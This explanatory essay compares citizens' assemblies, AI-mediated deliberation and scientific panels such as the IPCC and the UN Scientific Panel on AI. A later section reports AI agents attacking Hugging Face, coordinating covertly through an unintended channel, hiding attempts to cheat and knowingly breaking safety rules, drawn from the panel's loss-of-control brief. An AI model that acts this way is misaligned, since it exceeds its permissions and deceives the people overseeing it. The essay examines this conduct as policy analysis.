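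Several members read a declaration at the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow on 1 November 2021, about seven weeks before the assembly ended. Bürgerrat's *Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021) reports that it called for drastic cuts in emissions and limiting warming to 1.5°C. Governments had already adopted that limit as a goal in the Paris Agreement, so the declaration added little to what they had promised. The UN Secretary-General praised the assembly, but no government had agreed to respond to it, and Curato and colleagues found that it struggled to influence the negotiations. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees and her research centre helped found it, so these criticisms are unlikely to come from hostility to the project.

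### Public deliberation about AI

Most large public consultations on AI have been closer to surveys than to the French convention. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, runs a series called Global Dialogues. Each round asks roughly a thousand people in dozens of countries about AI. Participants answer in their own words and then vote on each other's answers, which shows where people in different countries agree.

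This format is cheap enough to repeat every few months, so it can keep up with a fast-changing technology. But participants don't spend weekends questioning witnesses or drafting proposals together, so the results are good evidence of what people think about AI now and much weaker evidence of what they would think after studying a difficult trade-off. AI companies and governments can use the answers but have no duty to respond to them.

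The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University gives participants more preparation. In its deliberative polls, a random sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. In 2023, the lab ran a deliberative poll for Meta on AI chatbots, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a machine.

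In 2025, the lab held a similar forum on AI agents with several technology companies. Participants in the United States and India were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than handling medical or financial matters, and they wanted users to approve important actions first. These answers are useful for judging acceptable risk because they show the conditions under which people would accept a product. However, the companies helped to choose the subject and were free to ignore the answers. A company might be willing to ask how chatbots should behave but not whether it should build a more dangerous model.

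### AI as a mediator

Facilitators and translators are expensive, and AI could do some of their work. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might support, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. Members saw the most promising statements, criticised the winning one and chose between revised versions.

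The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The researchers obtained similar results in an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

The human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system is better than a trained facilitator. Participants never spoke to each other and saw the group's opinions only through the statements. The system did not check whether those opinions were true, so a group that shares a factual mistake could agree on it more easily with the system's help.

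People may also be reluctant to use such a system. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch gave each person in a representative sample of Germans a description of either an AI-led or a human-led discussion. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion, though these effects were weaker among people who saw more benefits in AI. An assembly on AI that used an AI mediator might therefore deter many of the sceptics it needs.

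AI summaries could also misrepresent members' views. When Spangher and colleagues had language models write comments on proposed regulations, the comments contained much less opposition than those written by people. An AI mediator with the same bias might change "ban this" to "introduce suitable safeguards", which more members could accept even though fewer would have proposed it. Using AI to translate and to sort large numbers of comments seems safer, as long as members can check the results against the originals.

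### Who chooses the witnesses

An assembly's organisers could steer it by choosing which experts speak. Giraudet and colleagues saw that experts at the French assembly usually spoke in turn and couldn't challenge each other's evidence, although the IEA describes members as hearing experts with conflicting opinions. The committee in charge invited most of the experts at its own discretion and ignored several requests from members, and one of its co-chairs spoke as an expert.

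The members were still hard to steer on the subjects they discussed. They dropped the carbon tax, and they backed lower speed limits even though most of the experts had not suggested them. They had much less control over the choice of subjects. All five groups dealt with the use of energy rather than its supply, so the convention largely ignored the role of nuclear power, one of the main questions in French climate policy. The convention also benefited the body that hosted it, whose future Macron had questioned. The final report recommended giving that body a larger role, although this had little to do with emissions.

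An organiser could reduce these problems by letting opposing sides each choose some of the witnesses, having the witnesses question each other, and giving members time to call witnesses of their own. Members should also be able to change the question, because an assembly on AI that is asked only how to label chatbots can't tell the government that people want fewer of them.

### Whether 100 people can speak for billions

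Even a perfect lottery can produce an unrepresentative group if the group is small. If half of a population holds an opinion, the share who hold it in a random group of 100 will be between about 40% and 60% in 95% of draws. With 1,000 members, the range narrows to between 47% and 53%. A people of about 80 million, or 1% of humanity, has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of having no member in a group of 100. The Global Assembly had nobody from the Pacific islands, where rising seas threaten whole countries. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* says the organisers hope to use 1,000 points in future.

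Supporters can reply that an assembly, unlike an opinion poll, mainly produces reasons and conditions, and that a single member can raise a problem the other 99 have missed. This is a good reply when the assembly gives advice, but not when it makes a close decision by majority vote. A vote of 52 to 48 in a group of 100 gives almost no evidence of how humanity would vote. It would be more convincing if several assemblies reached the same conclusion separately.

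The people who weren't chosen may not accept the result. When the French researchers asked members whom they spoke for, 36% said only themselves and 19% said the wider public. Among the public, only 28% were confident that randomly chosen citizens could deliberate productively on complex issues. Yet 63% of the same sample supported a permanent assembly of 150 such citizens with a veto over laws, perhaps because they trusted politicians even less.

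### Too little time for technical questions

After months of work, members of the French assembly still didn't know whether their proposals would meet the target they had been given. A few days before the final vote, advisers rated the effect of each measure only as low, medium or high, and nobody added up the effects. The Global Assembly met for 68 hours, less than a twentieth of the time each of Oregon's health commissioners spent ranking medical treatments.

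More weekends wouldn't turn the members into energy modellers, but they don't need that expertise because specialists can prepare the estimates and show how uncertain they are. In the earlier example of an AI model that helps criminals, experts might tell an assembly that releasing the model would add between $12 million and $80 million a year to ransomware losses, and that it would also help hospitals repair their software. Members could then say whether they would accept the release at the low figure, the high figure, both or neither. If they would accept it at both, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

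This division of labour works only if members receive the estimates early enough to question them. It also leaves the specialists with a lot of influence, so an assembly should hear from more than one team when estimates differ widely.

### Governments that keep what they like

CAST finds that national climate assemblies have had little influence on policy so far, possibly because governments have no good way of fitting their recommendations into normal procedures. But Smith says the French convention had more impact than most commentators believe, in an interview with Missions Publiques, an organisation that runs such events (*Citizens’ assemblies embody spaces of possibility and hope*). He blames part of the problem on short political memories and a lack of follow-up.

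Governments can have good reasons for rejecting a proposal, since elected politicians answer to all voters and have to fit each measure into a budget. The problem with the French process was that Macron promised much more than he could deliver, which made ordinary parliamentary changes look like a betrayal. Giraudet and colleagues recommend telling members at the start exactly what will happen to their proposals. A government could keep the power to refuse proposals but commit to answering each one publicly within six months, with reasons, and to holding a vote in parliament on the most important.

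No world government exists to promise a response to a global assembly's recommendations. The assembly's members could ask individual states or companies to promise one in advance. Without such promises, a global assembly can draw attention to an issue, but its recommendations have no clear way to influence decisions.

### Tasks for an assembly

The French convention's record supports asking a national assembly which risks are acceptable, who should bear them and what safeguards people want in return. Its members discussed fairness in detail, and most of their proposals gave poorer households extra help or exemptions. An assembly can also suggest options that politicians have overlooked. The evidence is much weaker for letting an assembly estimate probabilities or check whether a package of measures will work, since the French convention needed specialists for both and still didn't get a complete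 answer.

An assembly is too slow for emergencies and can't easily examine secret evidence, but it could set standards in advance for decisions that involve either. For AI, members might decide how large a benefit would justify a given danger to hospitals, who should compensate the victims, and which kinds of system nobody should build without consulting the public again. They could do this for one country using France's methods. No assembly has yet done it for the whole world with any government obliged to consider its conclusions.

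## International scientific panels: the IPCC, IPBES and the UN panel on AI

International scientific panels have closer ties to governments than the Global Assembly of 2021 did, which nobody had promised to answer. Governments create the panels, ask for their reports and meet to discuss the results. Panel members are specialists rather than people chosen by lot. The panels estimate risks and leave governments to judge which are acceptable.

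The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the usual model. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) has done similar work on the loss of species and habitats since 2012. As Oweke explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments help define both bodies' questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. Experts assess the evidence, write the reports and remain responsible for the scientific conclusions.

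### Who does what

An IPCC assessment has five main stages:

- Scoping. Specialists propose an outline, and governments amend and agree it.
- Choosing authors. Governments and observer organisations nominate specialists, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments makes the selection.
- Drafting and review. Authors assess published research instead of doing their own. Outside experts comment on one draft, and experts and governments comment on the next. The 234 authors of the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had more than 78,000 comments to deal with.
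- Approval. Authors condense the report into a summary for policymakers. Government delegates go through it line by line and must agree on every sentence by consensus. Authors attend and can refuse wording that the full report doesn't support.
- Acceptance. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing it.

IPBES works in much the same way, though its bureau shares responsibility with a panel of 25 experts, five from each UN region.

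### From draft to approved sentence

The IPCC's most famous sentence went through this process in 1995. A team led by the American climate scientist Ben Santer had reviewed research on whether people were already changing the climate. Some studies compared the observed pattern of warming with the patterns models predicted from greenhouse gases and from natural causes. The greenhouse pattern fitted increasingly well.

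According to people who attended the approval meeting in Madrid, the scientists wanted to call the human influence on climate "appreciable". Delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both major oil exporters, argued that the evidence was too preliminary. After a long dispute about adjectives, the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, suggested "discernible". The governments then approved this sentence: "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

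The approved word is weaker, since an influence can be discernible without being large. But it may be more accurate, because Santer's team had mainly studied whether scientists could detect a human influence.

After the meeting, Santer revised his chapter in response to comments and to bring it into line with the summary. Industry groups accused him of tampering with the science, while the IPCC's leaders defended the changes as normal procedure. The accusation was unfair to Santer, but if authors adjust a chapter after governments have agreed the summary, readers can't treat the chapter as a fully independent check on that summary.

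Approval didn't keep the wording weak forever. In 2021, governments accepted that it was "unequivocal" that people had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

### What approval buys and what it costs

Approval gives governments a share in the findings. If a minister's own delegates agreed to a sentence, the minister can hardly dismiss it as the opinion of foreign academics, and negotiators can start from the same facts. But governments can still resist findings they have approved. In October 2018, they approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

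The main drawback is how long assessments take. Oweke puts the assessment cycle at six to seven years for the IPCC and three for IPBES, and says that the IPCC's approval meetings have become harder as climate change has become more political. In 2024 and 2025, governments met repeatedly without agreeing even on when the next set of reports should appear.

The consensus rule also encourages caution. If each of 195 governments had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a sentence, the chance of at least one objection would be 86% (1 − 0.99¹⁹⁵). Authors may therefore avoid wording that governments are likely to dispute. Some objections push the other way, however, since small island states often ask for stronger language.

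Governments have sometimes removed material from summaries. In 2014, they cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the grouping could affect who would have to pay for reductions. The charts stayed in the full report, but people who read only the summary would not see them.

Such cases seem to be unusual. *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared successive versions of the summaries and found that government review and approval generally made the text longer, and that outright failures to agree were rare. The comparison can't detect sentences that IPCC authors never wrote because they expected an objection.

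### Whether the IPCC has understated climate change

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they fear overstating a threat more than understating it. If so, the IPCC's projections should usually have been too low.

Sea levels rose and Arctic sea ice shrank faster than the IPCC's projections. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012) found that seas had been rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate of 2 millimetres. Stroeve and colleagues (2007) found that September sea ice in the Arctic had shrunk by 7.8% a decade since 1953, while the models the IPCC was using showed an average decline of 2.5%.

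Hausfather and colleagues (2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the IPCC's first four reports. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. The IPCC's 1990 report projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade, but the actual rate was closer to 0.2°C. The IPCC also overstated a risk in its 2007 assessment, which wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

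The IPCC has understated some effects of warming, but it hasn't consistently understated warming itself. Its best-known underestimate came from scientists rather than governments. The 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, leaving out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because the scientists didn't think they could calculate it. The summary mentioned the omission, but a reader could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case. Scientists can produce a cautious report without political pressure, so removing governments from the process wouldn't necessarily prevent underestimates.

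### How the UN panel on AI began

In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up an advisory body on AI. A year later, the body recommended a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI governance, and member states accepted both in the Global Digital Compact. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance.

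Governments then had to decide how much control they wanted over the panel. Oweke, who now works at an American think tank, negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. By his account, the bloc wanted a loose link that would let governments guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Countries of the Global North strongly opposed giving governments any channel to influence the panel.

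Both positions had merit. Most developing countries have few specialists in advanced AI and can't test the leading models themselves, so without a formal role they might have little say over which questions the panel asked. But a government could use such a role to seek the removal of a paragraph on surveillance, as well as to ask for help with crop forecasting.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to satisfy both sides in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Their full paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts and four working groups. This was closer to the IPCC's layered structure. Governments rejected the council and settled on a single body of 40 experts.

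The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution founding the panel and the dialogue, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, so the panel's work does not cover autonomous weapons.

Governments agreed easily on the AI panel partly because they left so much undecided. In the IPCC and IPBES, an assembly of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, report preparation and decisions. The AI panel had no such assembly and no agreed procedures when it started. Oweke says governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution for political convenience. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore had to write the rules as well as administer them. At the first meeting, on 3 March 2026, Guterres told members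 they would have to establish their working methods and produce an assessment within a few months (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

A new body can work without complete rules for a while. The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, 23 years after it was founded. But rules that members write for themselves while already working on a report are less convincing to outsiders than rules that existed before anyone knew whom they would affect.

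### Choosing forty members

The UN ran an open call for members of its Scientific Panel on AI from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each seat. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, with "due consideration" for governments' nominations. No country could have more than two members. Several UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly 40 names.

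In February 2026, the Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" and said AI governance wasn't for the UN to dictate. The panel, however, can't set or enforce rules. American opposition is still a serious weakness, because many of the most advanced AI companies are in the United States and the panel can't make them share information. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, joined the panel anyway.

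The 19 women and 21 men on the panel come from 37 countries, and eight of them are African. People from Europe and North America hold fewer than half the seats, but they made up 79% of the specialists in the 2026 Delphi study of AI risks. But nationality is an imperfect guide to experience. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal has taught at Princeton, and Hoda Heidari of Iran at Carnegie Mellon. Both may bring knowledge that an American wouldn't have, but a panel can include many nationalities and still draw heavily on a few universities.

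Members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. All 40 terms end on the same day, so a future Secretary-General could propose an entirely new panel, which would have been harder with staggered terms.

### Companies, donors and the UN itself

Members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI have to declare any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. As UN experts, they also promise not to accept instructions from governments or anyone else. The panel doesn't explain, in its public description of the rules, whether outsiders can read the declarations or when a member must stay out of a discussion. Outsiders would need the declarations to look for the kind of pattern researchers found among drug advisers.

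Governments from all regions wanted to protect the panel from the influence of technology companies, but Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms, including Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind. His count leaves out Jian Wang, who founded the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory. Past employment may influence someone less than a current salary, but it is one of the usual ways companies capture a panel.

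Four members out of 40 can't outvote the rest, but they could have more influence in a group that works by broad agreement. Persistent objections there can lead to softer wording, as one government's objections can at the IPCC.

In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) made a different accusation, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. It also alleged that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. These claims come from one outlet's investigation, and sharing a donor with a company is a weaker tie than drawing a salary from it. Still, a rule that covers only company employees would not address such ties.

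The panel's own work also depends on donations from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. Fudan University observes that rich countries and a few foundations still pay for many bodies meant to serve poorer countries, and says this support should bring shared ownership, not only the donors' agenda.

Governments had wanted to keep UN agencies at a distance too, because they compete with each other for money and for control of AI policy. Oweke says member states preferred a secretariat drawn from many agencies to one provided by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with help from others. Three people from the United Nations University help draft and edit the panel's reports, and they answer to the panel on content.

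### The preliminary report

The UN panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* on 1 July 2026. Members produced it in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, to lead the work.

The members concluded that AI systems were improving faster than anyone could measure or govern them. They described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. They also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and some evidence that agents were already violating them. On the concentration of power, they cited estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers,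 and China 15%.

The panel also covered AI's benefits, such as earlier detection of breast cancer, and the shortage of AI tools in most of the world's languages. This breadth suits a body that has to be useful to every UN member. It also meant that the panel's members had to divide their limited time among catastrophic risk, child safety, jobs, farming and culture.

One finding of the UN panel on AI is a good argument for reporting quickly. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, the tasks would become roughly three to eight times longer between one annual report and the next, and more than a thousand times longer over a six-year IPCC cycle.

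The preliminary report states that it represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. This let 40 people finish in three months, but readers can't tell which members disagreed, or about what. A government would want to know, for instance, if all four company employees had objected to the same paragraph.

Governments received the report as a finished text. Its first audience was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where delegates could not approve or amend the findings. The Dialogue is a forum for all UN members, but it can't make or enforce rules. At the launch, Guterres had already told governments not to wait, adding that "we can no longer say we did not know", UN News reported in *‘The science is here’*.

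Fudan University's favourable review, published on the first day of the dialogue, praised the panel for treating developing countries as participants in governance rather than just customers, and for avoiding a simple choice between restricting AI and promoting it. It also noted that the members had had little time, and listed subjects that needed more work, including export controls on chips, copyright and liability for harm by AI agents. The reviewers were not entirely impartial, as they were pleased that the report recognised Chinese open models.

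### What the panel has done since July

The panel published its first thematic brief, on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, on 21 September, 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software tool that nobody had designed for communication between agents. It also reports that the agents hid their attempts to cheat and that some "sacrificed" themselves for the group.

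In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident*, the UN Scientific Panel on AI (2026) identifies three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it to do so. Members found that all three had occurred together in a real system. The simplest explanation was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. Members were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide that they have done so.

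The two explanations call for different remedies. If poor security was the whole problem, better isolation of test systems should solve it. If training produces the behaviour, stronger isolation will only delay the problem, because a more capable agent may find a way around it. One incident isn't enough to show which explanation matters more. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. Readers could make a similar mistake with the IPCC's sea-level range if they assume that whatever scientists can't calculate is zero.

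The panel's job is to synthesise existing research, so its brief depended on what OpenAI and outside investigators had found. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" in time for a gathering of world leaders.

Members emphasised different points in public. On the day the brief came out, Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Barral's employer would benefit from a calmer debate, but Ressa, too, criticised framing the debate as a choice between imminent extinction and no danger at all. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate.

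Three weeks later, Bengio joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in calling for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) says they wanted developers to keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so Bengio was free to sign. But the panel is supposed to avoid recommending policies, and a government that dislikes its findings can now point out that its co-chair campaigns for a particular policy.

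The brief has had some political support. On the day of its release, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control. At a summit in Barbados in November, Guterres called for an international framework with independent oversight, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Neither the declaration nor the speech binds any company.

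### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which began before the UN panel. Britain commissioned it after hosting the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, an interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026.

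| | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Benefits and risks of non-military AI | Mainly the risks of advanced general-purpose AI |
| Authors | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed | A chair and a team of specialist writers |
| Governments' role in choosing people | Could nominate candidates, then voted on the appointments | Britain chose the chair, and governments nominate an advisory panel |
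| Review | No government approval; wider consultation followed the preliminary report | Advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on drafts |
| Disagreement | "Broad consensus", with no named dissents | Authors describe disputes among researchers in the text |
| Time to first publication | About three months from the first meeting | About six months from the summit to the interim version |

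Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated advisers for the first full report. Governments can therefore comment without having to agree on every sentence, and the writers keep control of the content. This gives governments less of a stake in the findings than they have in the IPCC's, but no single government can hold up publication.

Britain has more influence over the process than any other country. Eight of the 13 people in the secretariat for the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) worked for the UK AI Security Institute. The other five were at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have also reviewed drafts, which helps to catch technical errors but lets the companies argue against unwelcome passages before publication.

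The writers can respond to news between editions. They published two shorter updates in October and November 2025, before the UN panel had any members.

The two bodies are not fully independent. Bengio chairs both, and Bernhard Schölkopf, a German computer scientist, sits on the UN panel and is listed as an expert on the November update. The UN panel's preliminary report also cites the October update as evidence. A government might take more notice if both bodies reached the same conclusion, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 1.3 independent judges (2 ÷ 1.5), not two. Bengio is among the most respected researchers in the field, and his double role may prevent wasted effort, but it also means that any blind spot of his could affect both reports.

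### How well each body works

The IPCC has the strongest scientific process of the four, because thousands of outside reviewers examine its drafts and anyone can read how the authors responded. It is also fairly inclusive: 44% of the authors for its latest full assessment came from developing countries and economies in transition. Governments can weaken a summary but have much less control over the underlying chapters. The IPCC's slow pace is tolerable for climate change because the planet warms by about 0.2°C a decade, but a panel on AI could not work that slowly.

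IPBES is faster than the IPCC and goes further in recognising different kinds of knowledge. It has formal procedures for using the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities, who may notice the decline of a fish or a plant before any biologist does. Its best-known finding, in 2019, was that about a million species face extinction. That figure combines estimates of 5.5 million insect species, with 10% under threat, and 2.6 million other animal and plant species, with 25% under threat. The total is 1.2 million, which was rounded down. The insect percentage is tentative because specialists have assessed only a small share of insects. Governments still approved the headline figure, so line-by-line approval evidently doesn't rule out a bold estimate.

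The International AI Safety Report is strongest on technical depth and speed. It is weak on independence from its sponsors, because one government commissioned it, supplies most of its secretariat and could stop funding it. Many countries also have no adviser on the report. This matters more for deciding which risks deserve attention than for technical questions such as whether a model can write malware.

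The UN Scientific Panel on AI is the more inclusive of the two AI bodies, and no government can edit its findings. Its members are highly qualified, but 40 part-time experts with a broad mandate can't examine each subject as closely as a specialist team. The panel has shown it can respond to an incident within about ten weeks. Its independence is harder to judge because outsiders know so little about its rules and its members' interests. Publishing the rules and interests, along with the reasons for any dissent, would take very little effort and wouldn't slow the panel down. It has until its first comprehensive report, due in 2027, to do so.

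## Designs that combine experts and the public

Scientific panels and citizens' assemblies each do only part of a risk assessment. Some procedures combine these parts and assign each to different people.

The US National Research Council described the general approach to combining experts and the public in a 1996 report on how to explain risks to the people who make decisions about them. Wise decisions often require detailed science, but the council pointed out that neither the officials who decide nor the people who live with their decisions are experts in it. The council recommended an "analytic-deliberative process", in which specialists analyse the risk and people discuss what to study and what the results mean. In the report's chapter *Deliberation*, the council treats analysis and deliberation as complementary and says that every task in understanding a risk needs both.

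Discussion without good analysis can produce promises that nobody can keep. In 1989, the US government agreed to clean up the Hanford nuclear weapons site in Washington State by 2018, because 30 years seemed reasonable. The National Academies note that the agreement included a deadline for removing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, from the groundwater, although no technology existed to do it.

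More analysis and discussion also take time. Another National Academies chapter, *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, describes a tension between wanting more of both and needing to finish, and leaves much of the balance to the officials in charge. The committee presented six case studies but didn't claim that the risks were described successfully in any of them. The report explains the principles well but offers little evidence that they work.

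### Renn's three steps

The German sociologist Ortwin Renn worked out a more specific procedure, building on citizen panels that Peter Dienel had developed in the early 1970s. Renn, Webler and colleagues (1993), in *Public participation in decision making*, divide the work into three steps:

- Criteria. Researchers ask interest groups what matters to them and arrange the answers in a "value tree", with general values such as health at the top and measurable indicators such as hospital admissions at the bottom. They then merge the groups' trees. A group can give a criterion no weight, but it can't remove one that another group wants.
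- Estimates. Experts from different disciplines and with different views estimate how each option would perform on each criterion.
- Weighing. Panels of 20 to 25 randomly chosen citizens spend several days hearing witnesses, decide how much each criterion matters and recommend an option.

Renn and his colleagues don't let interest groups score the options, because each group would probably adjust its scores to favour the option it already preferred.

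The estimates come from a Group Delphi, which takes a day or two. Experts fill in a questionnaire in groups of three or four. The groups whose answers are furthest from the median must defend them in front of everyone, and then the organisers reshuffle the groups and repeat the exercise. The result is a range of estimates with reasons for the disagreements. The experts lose the anonymity of an ordinary Delphi study, but they can quickly discover when they have only misunderstood each other.

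The researchers score each option by multiplying its performance on each criterion by the weight the citizens gave that criterion and adding the results. Citizens don't have to accept the option with the highest score. If they prefer another, the researchers ask them why, which may reveal a value the tree left out.

### West German energy and New Jersey sludge

In 1982, the West German research ministry commissioned a study to find out which of four energy policies citizens would prefer once they were informed. Renn's team collected 141 criteria from 13 interest groups, and about 30 experts helped estimate how each policy would perform. Then 24 panels of about 25 people met for four days in different parts of the country.

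The panels unanimously rejected the policy with a high energy supply and favoured conservation and efficiency. They considered nuclear power undesirable but necessary for the time being, and they wanted stricter environmental rules for fossil fuels even if energy prices rose. Only 20% of the people invited took part. The participants resembled the population in age, gender and education, but hardly any self-employed people could spare four days.

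A board of scientists, administrators and interest-group representatives reviewed the study. The reviewers valued the criteria and the expert estimates, but many doubted that the citizens' recommendations had any authority. They objected that the panels were accountable to nobody, that organisers could manipulate them, and that untrained people couldn't handle complex data. All the reviewers thought panels could deal with local questions such as where to build a road. Local councils had adopted panels' technically feasible recommendations, but those cases were an easy test because they involved no major conflicts.

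The first American trial was harder. In 1988, New Jersey's environmental department wanted a panel to propose conditions for a project that would spread sewage sludge on a university's experimental farm. Renn, Webler and Johnson (1991), in *Public Participation in Hazard Management*, report that nine experts found the state's rules more than adequate for every contaminant except lead. The experts expected residents to worry about smells, traffic and groundwater, but the residents worried more about the long-term effects on farming and about their town's image changing from a farming community to a waste dump.

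During the second weekend, the residents decided to run their own meetings without the researchers. They rejected the project, and the university withdrew its proposal. Renn and his colleagues concluded that Americans are more suspicious of procedures that somebody else has designed, and recommended discussing the agenda with participants two weeks beforehand.

The researchers' changes to the procedure may also explain the revolt. They invited the farm's neighbours and local interest groups to join as participants rather than witnesses, and they stopped paying people. The department had also asked only for conditions on the project, which assumed that it would go ahead. Renn and colleagues themselves say that panels don't suit yes-or-no decisions about a site, because participants may feel obliged to choose no action. They also advise against panels where one region or group would bear much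 more of the harm than others, because people don't accept randomly chosen citizens as negotiators for those groups. Many global risks would harm some regions or groups much more than others.

### Save 2050

Renn's panels involved hundreds of people at most. In *Save 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a forecasting platform for the whole world, though it doesn't exist yet. They fear that advanced AI, economic growth and environmental damage could reach a crisis at about the same time, and they want people to see possible futures early enough to change them.

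Any person, organisation or AI agent could register a forecast with its date, place, probability and evidence. The platform would record which forecasts depend on others. For example, a forecast about energy policy affects forecasts about emissions, prices and migration. Computer simulations would combine the forecasts into several possible futures. Users could search these futures, for example by asking about rush-hour traffic in Beijing on the evening of 5 July 2050. They could also describe a scenario and see what might follow. The platform would regularly close forecasts that events had settled, revise others and save its earlier predictions for comparison.

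The hardest part is rewarding forecasts about 2050 before 2050. At an interest rate of 5%, a $100 prize paid in 2050 is worth about $31 in 2026. Zhang and his colleagues borrow a solution from futures markets, where traders settle gains and losses daily and can sell their positions. Suppose a forecaster pays $10 for a contract that pays $100 if some event happens by 2050. If others come to think the event is more likely and the price rises to $20 by 2030, she can sell the contract and double her money.

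But the price might have risen because of a fashion rather than better evidence, and no event before 2050 would correct it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they would also score each forecast by how it relates to other people's forecasts. This method, like the scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares.

Zhang and his colleagues also list ways the platform could fail. A widely trusted forecast of disaster could cause panic or resignation and so help cause the disaster. A forecast could also prevent the event it describes, for example if hospitals read that they face an attack and repair their software. The platform would then look wrong even though it had been useful. The researchers would phrase forecasts conditionally, such as "if nobody acts, then...". This is more honest but makes the forecasts harder to score,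 because if people do act, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

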